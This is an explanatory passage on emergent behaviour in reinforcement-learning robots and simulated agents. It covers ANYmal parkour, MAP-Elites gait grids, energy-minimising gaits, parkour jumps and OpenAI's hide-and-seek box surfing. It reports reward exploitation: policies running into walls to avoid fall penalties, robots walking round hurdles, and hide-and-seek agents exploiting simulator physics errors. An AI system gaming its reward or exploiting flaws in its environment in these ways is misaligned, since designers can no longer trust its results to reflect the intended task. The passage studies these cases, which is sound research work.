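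The fixed direction caused problems because a robot might finish one obstacle facing the wrong way for the next. Hoeller and colleagues report that they solved this by adding mirror images to the training data. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues tested this remedy in detail in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024). Without it, a simulated ANYmal usually learned to climb in one direction only, always starting with the same leg. If it began with its back to the box, it turned round, climbed up, and turned again on top to face the way the task required. The team's explanation is that training magnifies any small asymmetry that appears.

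The remedy turns each recorded step into four: the original, its left-right mirror image, its front-back mirror image, and a copy mirrored both ways. If a front-leg movement works well on a box in front of the robot, the front-back copy makes the same movement of the hind legs more likely when the box is behind it.

There is a mathematical snag. The learning algorithm weighs each step by a ratio, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. A lopsided policy almost never takes some of the mirrored actions, so their old probability is close to zero and the ratio can become enormous. Mittal and colleagues put the old probability of the original action in the denominator instead:

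$$\frac{\pi_{\theta}(K_g[a] \mid L_g[s])}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the recorded situation and action, $L_g[s]$ and $K_g[a]$ are their mirror images, $\pi_{\theta_k}$ is the old policy, and $\pi_\theta$ is the updated one. This treats the mirrored step as if it came from a mirrored copy of the old policy. The approximation works as long as the policy starts roughly symmetrical, which the team achieved with small initial network weights.

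In simulation, mirroring raised the average total reward for climbing from 15.5 to 17.5, over 500 attempts per goal. The largest difference between equivalent goals, such as a box in front and a box behind, fell from 1.02 to 0.12. On the physical ANYmal, policies without mirroring made the robot spin round so fast that it often lost track of the terrain and misstepped. With mirroring, the robot climbed forwards and backwards.

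Mittal and colleagues also tried subtracting points for asymmetry, but this worked less well. The penalty pulls two mirrored behaviours together regardless of which is better, whereas mirrored data favour the one that earns more reward. *SWAP* (2026), a later paper on robot parkour, also found a penalty for asymmetry to be of limited use. Without symmetry constraints, policies learning to climb boxes often came to rely too heavily on one front leg, the kind of lopsided habit that Rudin and colleagues had noticed in 2022. Adding the penalty helped only slightly, and policies trained with or without it ended up running into the wall, which avoided the penalties for falling. *SWAP* instead built the symmetry into the network itself.

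### New movements in the parkour work

When Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal to climb down from boxes up to a metre high, the simulated robot jumped off the top. Nothing breaks in the simulator, but jumping could have damaged the real 55-kilogram robot. So the team ended the training episode whenever the feet hit the ground too hard. The robot then learned to kneel at the edge, reach down with its front legs, and hook its back legs over the box while it lowered itself.

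In simulation, the policy that chose between skills also used the jumping skill in a way that nobody had planned, to turn on the spot in narrow places. Training on boxes with random starting and finishing directions had made the jumping skill better than the others at such turns.

Five skills were near the limit for this arrangement. When Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) increased the number to nine in *Parkour in the wild*, the policy in charge stopped using some of them. The team then trained a single network to imitate all nine skills and improved it with further reinforcement learning, in which the robot was still given a place to reach and a deadline. This network worked directly from four depth cameras.

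The robot also learned to look before climbing. With the original climbing skill, trained using a nearly perfect map, it walked right up to the box before lifting a leg, and from there its cameras could not see the top. After the further training, it stopped farther back and tilted its body until the top came into view. The reward had no term for seeing, but a robot that can see the edge is less likely to miss it. The behaviour appeared consistently across training runs and obstacle shapes.

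On the physical robot, the new policy also used its knees more than the original skills had. Landing on the knees is safer than trying to land straight on the feet, but it wears out the motors faster. The policy's memory was short, so if the robot stood for a few seconds in front of a box too close for its cameras to see, it walked into the box instead of climbing it.

In simulation, the 2025 policy succeeded in 94.9 per cent of attempts on scanned rubble that it had not trained on. On another new terrain, a platform surrounded by stepping stones, it succeeded in only 54.4 per cent. More training that included this terrain raised the figure to 92.4 per cent. A physical ANYmal running the policy also crossed unfamiliar rubble at search-and-rescue training sites, with no external sensors.

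### Taking the clock away

*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the time remaining from the inputs to the policy that controls the robot. The reward for reaching the target still comes only in the last four seconds of the episode. Any target more than 2 metres away is also given to the policy as 2 metres away. The robot can therefore keep walking without anyone giving the policy a false deadline. It should also be harder for such a policy to wait and then sprint, because its inputs don't show when the sprint has to begin.

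Zhang and colleagues nevertheless discourage the robot from standing still or rushing. It earns a reward for moving towards the target only at speeds between 0.3 and 2 metres per second. An episode ends early if the robot moves less than half a metre in five seconds while still more than a metre from its goal. The robot also loses points for spinning quickly and for leaping on flat ground. These rules partly limit its speed, which the 2022 design had left open, but it can still choose its pace within those limits.

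The same rewards produced policies for two physical robots, an ANYmal and the two-legged LimX TRON1. Zhang and colleagues report that their controllers can climb up and down obstacles at least as high as those earlier controllers could handle, and that they cope better with unfamiliar terrain. Training still takes a lot of computation, the equivalent of about 60 days on one graphics card for the ANYmal policies.

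Agile robots do not always need a place and a deadline. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) commanded their four-legged robot, KAIST HOUND, by speed instead. The physical robot leapt over a step 60 cm high and briefly reached 6 metres per second while jumping down a staircase. An optimisation program had first computed 180,000 example movements, from which the robot learned to trot and to bound, so it did not have to discover jumping by itself. Reinforcement learning then taught it when to use each gait. In the 2022 comparison, where policies started with no examples, a speed command was a severe handicap at gaps and pits. KAIST HOUND's success suggests that good examples can make up for much of that handicap.

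## Walking robots that learned not to use their feet

Each ANYmal training run improved a single policy, whereas *quality-diversity search* builds a large collection of them. It sorts behaviours into types and looks for the best of each type, even if that one performs far worse than the best overall. Two research groups used such a search to collect gaits, sorted by how much each foot touched the ground. Both assumed that a robot couldn't walk with its feet off the ground the whole time, but in both cases the search found simulated robots that could.

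### A grid of gaits for a six-legged robot

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a robot that could find a new way to walk within about two minutes of breaking a leg. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors. Its controller used 36 numbers to set the size and timing of the joint movements, and each number could take 21 values. That allows more than $10^{47}$ combinations, far too many to try on a damaged robot.

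The team therefore prepared a collection of gaits in advance, using a simulation of the undamaged robot. They scored each gait by the distance it covered in a set direction in five seconds. They also recorded the share of time each foot spent on the ground and sorted it into one of five levels: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. With five levels for each of the six feet, this gave a grid of $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells.

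The search algorithm, called MAP-Elites, fills the grid like this:

1. Generate 400 random controllers, simulate each one, and put it in the cell that matches its foot contact.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy the controller stored there.
3. Mutate the copy. Each of the 36 numbers has a 5 per cent chance of changing to a random value, so about two of them change.
4. Simulate the mutated copy and work out which cell it belongs to, which may not be its parent's cell.
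5. If that cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell already has an occupant, keep whichever of the two is faster.
6. Go back to step 2.

Cully and colleagues stopped after 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

A gait competes only with others in its own cell, so a slow limp that never uses the middle left leg can survive alongside a much faster gait that uses all six. The limp can also become the ancestor of a fast gait in another cell, because a small mutation may change which feet touch the ground. After 20 million simulations each, MAP-Elites had filled about 83 per cent of the grid and random controllers about 55 per cent. The stored gaits averaged 0.22 metres per second with MAP-Elites and 0.06 with random controllers.

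### The cell for no foot contact

One of the 15,625 cells required all six feet to stay off the ground. According to a collection Clune co-wrote with Lehman and others, the team thought this was impossible, but the search filled the cell. The video showed that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The robot started on its feet, but the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second to capture the settled gait.

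The cell was easier to fill than it sounds, because Step 5 stores any controller in an empty cell, even if the robot goes nowhere. A robot lying on its belly with its legs raised might have qualified, but surprisingly, the robot managed to walk.

The design of the legs probably helped. The third motor in each leg always cancelled the movement of the second, which kept the lower leg vertical. When the body was upside down, the foot was therefore at the top of the lower leg and the elbow at the bottom. The search then only had to find a rhythm that pushed the elbows against the floor.

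### Damage tests on the physical robot

Lehman and colleagues describe the elbow walk only in simulation. Cully's team tested the damage recovery on the physical robot, which used the grid as a list of predictions. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured how fast it actually went, and corrected the predictions for similar gaits. After the first test, the correction is approximately

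$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x, \chi)\,\bigl(p - P(\chi)\bigr)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the speed that the simulation predicted for gait type $x$, and $\mu(x)$ is the corrected prediction. The robot has just tested type $\chi$ and measured a speed of $p$. The factor $k(x,\chi)$ measures how similar the two types are, from 1 for identical types to almost 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the simulation predicted 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. If another gait has a similarity of 0.5 to the first and a predicted speed of 0.28, its prediction drops to $0.28 + 0.5 \times (0.10 - 0.30) = 0.18$. A very different gait predicted to reach 0.25 keeps that prediction, so it is the better one to test next. One failure can therefore rule out a family of gaits that rely on the broken leg, without the robot identifying which leg is broken. The full method also gives a small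 bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops testing when its best measured speed reaches 90 per cent of the highest remaining prediction.

Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 240 times on the physical robot, 40 times in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speeds, in metres per second, with those of a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

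| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with an unrepaired leg, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5 per cent of these runs took more than 134 seconds, slightly longer than the two minutes the team advertises.

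The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it can't change when a leg breaks, so a separate experiment in simulation is more informative. After 17 trials with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second, compared with 0.21 for picking gaits from the grid at random and keeping the fastest. Two established learning methods that searched the 36 numbers directly, without the grid, reached 0.04 and 0.02. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a varied collection of working gaits, and choosing the next test carefully, rather than at random, added less.

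The physical robot was unlikely to choose the elbow walk, even if it would have worked. The robot measured its progress with a camera mounted on top of its body. When damage made it flip over, the software could report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. The team therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. A robot walking on its elbows would have had its camera underneath, so it might well have scored zero.

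### A humanoid without a height limit

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, combined the same idea with reinforcement learning. They worked with several simulated bodies, the hardest of which was a humanoid with 17 controls. The reward favoured forward progress and stability and charged for energy. The grid had one axis for each foot, defined by

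$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \delta_i(s_t)$$

where $\delta_i(s_t)$ is 1 if foot $i$ touches the ground at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ is the length of the episode. A foot that never leaves the ground has $m_i = 1$. The search tries to make the sum of the rewards over all the cells as large as possible, so it gains by filling an empty cell as well as by improving an occupant.

Batra's algorithm, PPGA, replaces random mutation with training. It starts from one policy and briefly trains three copies of it. One copy is trained to earn more task reward, one to keep the left foot on the ground more, and one to do the same with the right foot. The change in each copy's network weights gives a direction for altering the original policy. PPGA mixes the three directions in random proportions to make 300 new policies per round and places them in the grid. It then moves the starting policy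 in the direction of the mixtures that improved the grid most. A proportion can be negative, so some mixtures push towards less foot contact.

PPGA filled an average of 98.67 per cent of a 100-cell grid, but it filled only 32.06 per cent when the team removed the two foot-contact directions. The best policy scored almost the same either way, 9,677 with them and 9,653 without. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 9,651 but filled hardly any of the grid. A full grid doesn't mean every gait in it is good. In one of the published gaits, a fast jump, the left foot touches the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

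The stranger gait comes from an account that Batra's team later gave to Dharna and colleagues. The humanoid task normally ends an episode when the torso drops below a set height, and the team wondered what PPGA would find without that limit. They had assumed that zero foot contact was impossible, because a foot that never touches the ground seemed to make no sense for a walking robot. With the limit removed, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air as if gliding along the ground. Contact was close to zero for both feet.

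The team saw this gait themselves in simulation, but they did not report its speed or how many training runs produced it. Their 2023 paper leaves real robots to future work.

### How the height limit helps and what it hides

Like other rules that end an episode when the robot falls, the height limit saves computing time and removes what can be a large amount of noise from the scores.

Suppose a good step leads to walking worth 10 points, and then the robot falls. If it thrashes about until time runs out, it might lose anywhere from 0 to 20 points in energy penalties, so the same step could look like a gain of 10 in one episode and a loss of 10 in another. The algorithm would need many episodes to average out that noise. If the episode ends at the fall, the step leads to 10 points every time.

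The hip gait begins with a fall, so the limit ends the episode before any gliding starts, and the algorithm receives data only from a failed attempt to stand.

In a foot-contact grid, the limit can also put a fall in the wrong cell. If a humanoid drops below the limit after 50 steps of simulated time, with its feet on the ground for the first 30, and the episode ends there, foot contact is $30/50$, or 60 per cent. If the episode continues and the robot glides on its hips for the rest of 1,000 steps, contact falls to $30/1{,}000$, or 3 per cent. The first 50 steps are identical, but only the longer episode counts as walking with hardly any use of the feet.

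### No feet on the ground, but plenty of robot

Both teams measured contact between the feet and the ground, and mistakenly took a reading of zero to mean that the robot was not touching the ground at all. The measurement did not count contact by elbows or hips. As the teams describe them, neither score subtracted points for putting other body parts on the floor, whereas ANYmal's reward penalized collisions.

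Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among unexpected but valid solutions, while Dharna and colleagues put the hip gait in a section on exploiting weaknesses in the environment and say that it relied on bugs in the physics engine. Both gaits seem to fit better as valid solutions. Batra's team switched off the height limit on purpose, and they don't mention a bug. A real body can also push itself along on its hips, though perhaps not as smoothly. An unrealistically slippery floor may have helped, but finding out would require a test on hardware or in another simulator.

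Both searches were also built to produce variety. A search for the single fastest gait would not have needed to keep an elbow walk that was slower than an upright one. Here the grid had a cell for such a walk, and filling it improved the result. The researchers had therefore partly asked for odd gaits, but they wrongly expected this particular cell to stay empty.

Dharna and colleagues see the resemblance between the two cases as support for their view that such unexpected behaviour is the norm among learning systems. One algorithm mutates controllers at random and the other trains neural networks, but both teams chose to vary foot contact, so both searches were directed at the same unusual kind of gait. The resemblance is therefore less surprising, and weaker evidence about learning systems that aren't designed to seek variety.

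### When a large repertoire is worth having

Gaits that look pointless on an intact robot are worth keeping in case it breaks a leg. A limp that spares the middle left leg, for example, is normally a poor choice but becomes useful if the robot loses that leg. Such gaits can also help on ground that differs from the simulator's. In simulation, Cully's robot walked on slopes using gaits from its flat-ground collection, with and without damage, although the damaged robot did noticeably worse on slopes steeper than 10 degrees.

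Most of the collection is a nuisance to an engineer who needs one dependable walk. Building the collection takes a lot of computing, and someone has to remove the gaits that would scrape the casing or leave the camera facing the floor. The stored scores can also be misleading, because a mediocre policy may win its cell through one lucky attempt when chance affects the simulation. Batra and colleagues therefore averaged each policy's results over 10 simulated environments before storing it, and later tested each stored policy another 50 times.

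The grid does at least prevent an odd gait from replacing the walking gaits. A humanoid that glides on its hips fills one cell, and the walking gaits remain in other cells. Irpan's half-cheetah had only one policy, so when it learned to move on its back, it lost the upright run.

Even a large collection may lack the behaviour that a damaged robot needs. Cully and colleagues also tested a physical arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin after 14 kinds of damage. In 12 cases, the arm got within 5 cm of the centre of the bin in every run, but in the other two it succeeded in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs. The team had sorted the arm's behaviours only by where the gripper ended up and kept one way of reaching each spot, and the collection lacked the movements that would have worked after those two kinds of damage.

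## Gaits and jumps that emerged from simple rewards

Training has produced unprogrammed movements that engineers wanted, as well as ones of little use to them, such as a humanoid gliding on its hips. The useful ones include a different gait for each speed and a jump onto a box twice as high as the robot's hips. In these cases, the simulated ground encouraged much of the behaviour that engineers would otherwise have encouraged with extra terms in the reward.

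### Three gaits from a charge for energy

Horses walk, trot and gallop as they speed up, and the usual explanation is that each gait uses the least energy in its own range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a charge for energy would produce gaits in a robot too. They used the four-legged Unitree A1, which weighs 12 kilograms and has three motors in each leg, and trained three policies in simulation, one for each of three target speeds. The reward at each step was

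$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}^{\top}\dot{\mathbf{q}} + 20\,v^*$$

Here $v_x$ is the robot's forward speed, $v^*$ the target speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the rate of turning, so the first three terms favour moving straight ahead at the target speed. The fourth term penalises energy use, measured as mechanical power, which is the sum of each motor's torque $\tau$ times the speed of its joint $\dot{q}$. The last term rewards the robot for not having fallen. No term refers to the feet or the order in which they touch the ground.

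The bonus is needed because almost every other term in the formula subtracts points. Without it, a policy might score best by falling over at once, since a fall ends the episode. The bonus cancels the penalty for missing the target speed, so a robot that stands still scores about zero. A robot that moves at a target speed of 0.375 metres per second scores up to 7.5 points per step, minus the energy penalty. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and only later began to move.

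At the lowest speed the robot walked, putting down one foot at a time. At the middle speed it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At the highest speed it galloped for a few seconds and then bounced, landing on all four feet at about the same time and spending about half of each cycle in the air. The policies also worked on a physical A1, where the feet touched down in the same order as in simulation.

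| Target speed | Gait | Speed of the physical robot | Energy per metre, learned gait (simulation) | Energy per metre, hand-designed gait (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 0.396 m/s | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 0.914 m/s | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 1.714 m/s | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The physical speeds are averages of three trials. The robot also walked and trotted with two half-litre bottles of water strapped to its back, twice the heaviest load in training. The team did not test the bounce with this load, because the operator could not lift the robot off the ground quickly enough with the extra kilogram if something went wrong.

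The hand-designed gaits are easy to beat on energy use, since their controller isn't designed to save energy when it swings a leg. But Fu and colleagues also used that controller to force each gait on the simulated robot over a range of speeds. Trotting used the least energy only around the middle speed, while walking used less below it and bouncing used less above. At all three speeds, training had produced the type of gait that used the least energy.

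To compare the robot with animals, the team used the Froude number, $F = v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. Because the team chose the robot's target speeds, this match is less informative than the gaits the robot used, which were the ones a sheep would use at about those speeds.

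A single policy trained for all speeds at first learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. The team got smooth changes of gait by having the policy imitate the three specialised policies, whose gaits had emerged from the reward, at the start of its training.

### Why flat ground gave worse gaits

The simulated ground in these experiments had gentle random bumps. When Fu and colleagues removed them, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, even though the reward still penalized energy use.

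The likely reason is that on perfectly flat ground, with nothing to trip the robot or disturb its balance, it can drag its feet and lean to one side without falling. Barely lifting its feet also saves energy. On bumpy ground, a dragging foot catches, the robot falls and the episode ends. A fall halfway through a ten-second episode at the lowest speed forfeits up to 3,750 points of reward, before discounting and energy penalties, so the policy earns more by using a little extra energy to lift the feet and stay level. Fu and colleagues report that the bumps led to higher steps and a more robust robot, though they did not test separately how the bumps cured the tilt. Other teams get similar effects by adding a reward for lifting the feet and by shoving the simulated robot at random.

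The bumps alone were not enough. When the team kept them but removed the penalty for using energy, the robot tapped its feet rapidly on the ground. Joint movements that fast can burn out real motors.

The gait changed again after training on sharper bumps with more variation in friction and load. The physical robot walked across rocks and loose planks with no repeating pattern of footfalls, and it cut a step short when a foot hit something.

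In an earlier simulation study, *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) made a more general case for varied terrain. They argued that a policy trained in a single setting can overfit by learning a peculiar solution that works only there. Varied obstacles widen the score gap between such a solution and one that works everywhere. The DeepMind team trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The main reward was for forward speed, with a small penalty for torque and a few terms that differed between bodies. Each body's reward stayed the same on every course.

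The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls to walk round and raised platforms, rearranged for each episode. The two-legged walker learned to jump over gaps, crouch under platforms and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself. It did so reliably across training runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Learning was also faster on courses that gradually became harder. All of this took place in simulation, and the walker moved in a plane, which gave it the advantage that it could not fall sideways.

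### Trotting up to a gap and pronking across it

Terrain can help to explain why an animal or robot switches from one gait to another. In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) compared three possible reasons for switching: saving energy, reducing the peak forces on the body, and avoiding falls, which they call *viability*. A robot's state is viable if the robot can still avoid falling by choosing the right actions.

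Their policy controlled an A1 through four oscillators, one per leg, each of which moved a foot round a loop. The oscillators imitate circuits in the spinal cord that generate rhythm. On flat ground, the team locked them together to produce either a walk or a trot. Changing from a walk to a trot at the right speed both saved energy and let the robot withstand harder sideways pushes, so these tests cannot show which benefit is the reason for switching.

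In the next experiment, the team unlocked the oscillators and trained the simulated robot to cross eight gaps in a row, each 14 to 20 cm wide, with 14 cm of solid ground between them. The robot trotted up to the first gap and then pronked across, moving all four legs in step. This switch, which nobody had specified, made the timing of the strides more regular but raised the peak forces and energy use. The power used, divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, rose by 11 per cent, from 0.84 to 0.93.

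These before-and-after figures compare a trot on solid ground with a pronk over gaps, so some of the extra energy may be due to the gaps. A fairer comparison would use both gaits over the same gaps, but a robot locked into a trot crossed only 13 per cent of them. It crossed 48 per cent when locked into a walk and 25 per cent when locked into a bound.

The team also trained 64 policies, covering every combination of four weights (zero, low, medium and high) for each of the three reasons. All 16 policies with zero weight on viability stood still. This is to be expected, because the viability term rewarded moving forward without falling, and without it the robot had no incentive to move. Shafiee and colleagues also call the importance of this term unsurprising.

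The better evidence comes from a policy with a medium weight on viability and none on energy or force. It still switched gait and crossed 98.67 per cent of the gaps, although the switch raised its energy use and peak forces. Saving energy was therefore not necessary for the change of gait. In two other successful policies, energy use fell after the switch even though the reward gave it no weight, so a saving can also be a by-product. The best policy, with a high weight on viability and low weights on energy and force, crossed 99.25 per cent of 2,400 gaps.

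This is consistent with the result of Fu and colleagues, whose robot could stay upright with several gaits. When there is little risk of falling, the energy penalty can determine which gait the robot uses. Over closely spaced gaps, most gaits end in a fall, and the penalty matters only in choosing among the rest.

Shafiee and colleagues go further and suggest that avoiding falls could be the primary and universal reason for changing gait, including in animals. Their evidence for this is thin, because they tested gaps on a robot and every gap ran straight across its path. They point out that a different arrangement, such as different gaps under the left and right legs, would probably have produced a different gait.

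A physical A1 robot crossed four gaps of 30, 21, 18 and 14 cm at 1.3 metres per second. It changed from a trot to a pronk at the first gap and back again after the last. The team supplied the distances to the gaps from a matching run in simulation instead of having the robot sense them, so the test shows that real motors can perform the switch, but not that the robot could find gaps for itself.

### A jump onto a box twice hip height

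The A1 did use its own camera in Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*. A single neural network turned images from one depth camera, which measures distances, into commands for the joints. The main part of the reward was

$$r = \min\bigl(\langle \mathbf{v}, \hat{\mathbf{d}} \rangle,\; v_{\text{cmd}}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the robot's velocity and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction of the next waypoint, a marker the team placed on the simulated course. The product $\langle \mathbf{v}, \hat{\mathbf{d}} \rangle$ is the robot's speed towards that waypoint. The reward rises with this speed up to the commanded speed, $v_{\text{cmd}}$, and then stays constant.

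That cap may help explain why a reward for speed produced good jumpers here, when ANYmal's velocity tracking did so badly at gaps. ANYmal lost reward for exceeding its commanded speed, but a robot here can accelerate before a jump and still earn the full speed reward. Shafiee's team also capped the reward for speed, and their robot accelerated from 1 to 1.5 metres per second to cross the gaps.

The physical A1 jumped onto a gym box 0.5 metres high, about twice the height of its hip joints. Cheng and colleagues break the jump down roughly as follows:

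1. The robot shortens its stride and lines up its front and rear feet at the right distance from the box.
2. It kicks back hard with its rear feet, which drives the body upwards.
3. It stretches its front feet out over the top edge as it rises.
4. When the front feet touch the top, it uses them to pull itself up.
5. It tucks in its rear legs to clear the edge, then returns to a walk.

The robot also jumped a gap of 0.8 metres, twice the distance between its front and rear feet.

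In simulation, 256 robots got an average of 99 per cent of the way along a course of increasingly high steps. On the physical robot, the team made five attempts at each difficulty of each terrain. On the hardest versions, the full method's success rate was 20 to 80 per cent higher than the alternatives', probably one to four more successes out of five. These results show that the jump was not a single lucky attempt, but five attempts are too few to measure reliability, because a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five about a third of the time.

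An earlier version of the reward measured speed relative to the robot's own body, so a robot that turned aside could still earn points for going forward. In simulation, the robot walked round the hurdles instead of jumping them. It could not walk round the high steps, and there it learned to walk into the step, bounce off with its feet and try again. It got only 14 per cent of the way along that course.

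The robot also tended to step very close to the edges of boxes and gaps, which saves energy. The team therefore subtracted points for any footstep within 5 cm of an edge. In simulation, policies trained without this penalty covered slightly more of the courses, 99 per cent on average compared with 98. The physical robot's camera and motors are less precise, and with those policies it sometimes missed the edge and fell.

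### How much was left to emerge

Cheng and colleagues overstate the case when they write that their "simple reward functions impose no priors", meaning no built-in assumptions about how the robot should move. The penalty near edges is an assumption about where feet should go, and the waypoints mark the route. The team also borrowed a set of penalties from earlier work and, as in ANYmal's training, gave the simulated robots harder courses as they improved. Walking on the front legs was also something the team chose. They rewarded the robot for pointing its nose straight down, and it learned how to balance through training.

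The other studies made similar choices in the reward, the terrain or the control of the body:

| Work | What training worked out | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Heess and colleagues | When and how to jump, climb or crouch | Obstacles that required those movements; limits on the walker's posture; a bonus for the humanoid when it stayed up |
| Fu and colleagues | The order and timing of the footfalls | Bumpy ground; joint commands close to a standing pose; an early end to the episode if the body tilted or sank |
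| Shafiee and colleagues | The timing between the legs over gaps | A stepping motion for each leg; a row of regular gaps; a penalty for tilting the body |
| Cheng and colleagues | The sequence of movements in a jump | Waypoints; a penalty near edges; courses of rising difficulty |

In Fu's experiment, the policy could move the joints' target angles by at most 23 degrees from the standing pose, and those of the sideways hip joints by only 9. An episode ended when the body pitched by more than 11 degrees or rolled by more than 23. It is unsurprising that the robot stayed on its feet, because under these rules it could hardly have learned to walk on its elbows. The walk, trot and bounce can still fairly be called emergent, because the limits allowed all three and the reward did not name any of them.

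The robot's body also affects what it learns. All three physical tests used the same model of robot, so they show little about what robots with other bodies would learn. ANYmal, which had a different body and a different reward, learned a diagonal gait with three phases.

Some emergent movements are expected. Fu's team set out to test an idea from biology that predicted a different gait at each speed, and jumping is not very surprising in a robot trained on boxes and gaps. The failures along the way, such as the tilted gaits on flat ground and the robot that walked round the hurdles, were probably more surprising.

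### Longer jumps in 2026

Recent parkour robots rely on more built-in knowledge. *PUMA* (2026) argues that trial and error alone limits how well a robot can exploit the terrain, and proposes adding prior knowledge about footholds. *SWAP* (June 2026) lists 16 reward terms, builds in symmetry, and uses recorded motion to impose a style.

Its physical robot, a 72-kilogram machine called Apollo, leapt a gap of 2.13 metres and climbed a platform 1.63 metres high, which the team says are records for a four-legged robot. Before a leap, Apollo braces its front legs against the take-off edge and drives its hind legs into the ground, a manoeuvre it learned in simulation. None of the listed reward terms describes this manoeuvre. Several discourage jumping by subtracting points for vertical speed and body tilt. But the robot also earns points for keeping up its commanded speed, which it cannot do if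 it stops at the gap.

Part of the record is due to Apollo's size. The gap it crossed was about three times the distance between its front and rear hips, and the platform it reached was about three times its hip height. Cheng's much smaller A1 had managed twice its own dimensions in 2023, and *SWAP* reports that another small robot, weighing 12.7 kilograms, managed three times on both measures. Matching that ratio is still difficult for a robot of Apollo's size, because it has to lift every kilogram more than twice as high.

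Outdoors, Apollo also climbed a wet, metre-high granite platform, even though both front legs slipped. The team gives no success rates for the physical robot's jumps and has not yet tested it thoroughly on stepping stones, where it would have to place each foot precisely.

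## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited errors in simulated physics

The players in a hide-and-seek experiment at the AI company OpenAI were simulated round bodies in a physics engine called MuJoCo, not physical robots. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained them in two teams and reported the results in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The players learned to build forts and climb ramps. They also learned to ride boxes across the floor in a way no real walker could copy, and to win by running away for ever or by pushing objects out through the walls.

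### Six strategies from one score

Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. A player could push itself along the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, every hider received

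$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker can see any hider} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and every seeker received the opposite. A player that went too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10 points. The reward did not mention boxes or ramps.

All the players used the same policy and practised against each other, so whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder game. Six strategies emerged in turn:

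| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Moving boxes together and locking them to make a fort | Hiders | 25 million |
| Dragging a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | 100 million |
| Taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding a box to the fort ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
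| Locking the boxes as well, before building | Hiders | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from the paper. The counts are approximate. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues write that their standard set-up took 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, before the agents learned to lock the ramps.

The team had expected the contest to end there, because the seekers could no longer use their only tool. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing surprised them. It took roughly 250 million more games to appear, so a team that stopped training after the first four strategies would have seen no sign that the arena allowed it. When Baker and colleagues updated the policy from much smaller batches of experience, the agents did not even learn to lock the ramps.

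### How to ride a box without touching the floor

To surf, a seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, which it could climb but not move. The seeker climbed the ramp, got onto the box, grabbed it, rode it to the hiders' fort and jumped in.

In real physics, an agent could not ride a box this way. A person walks by pushing back on the floor, which pushes the person forward. Someone standing on a box pushes back on the box instead, and the box pushes the person forward with the same force. The two forces cancel, so the pair gets no steady push in either direction.

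In the simulation, a movement command applied a force $F$ directly to the player's body, whether or not the player was touching the ground, and nothing received an equal push the other way. Once the player had grabbed the box beneath it, the two moved together. In a simplified calculation, their acceleration is

$$a = \frac{F - f}{m_p + m_b}$$

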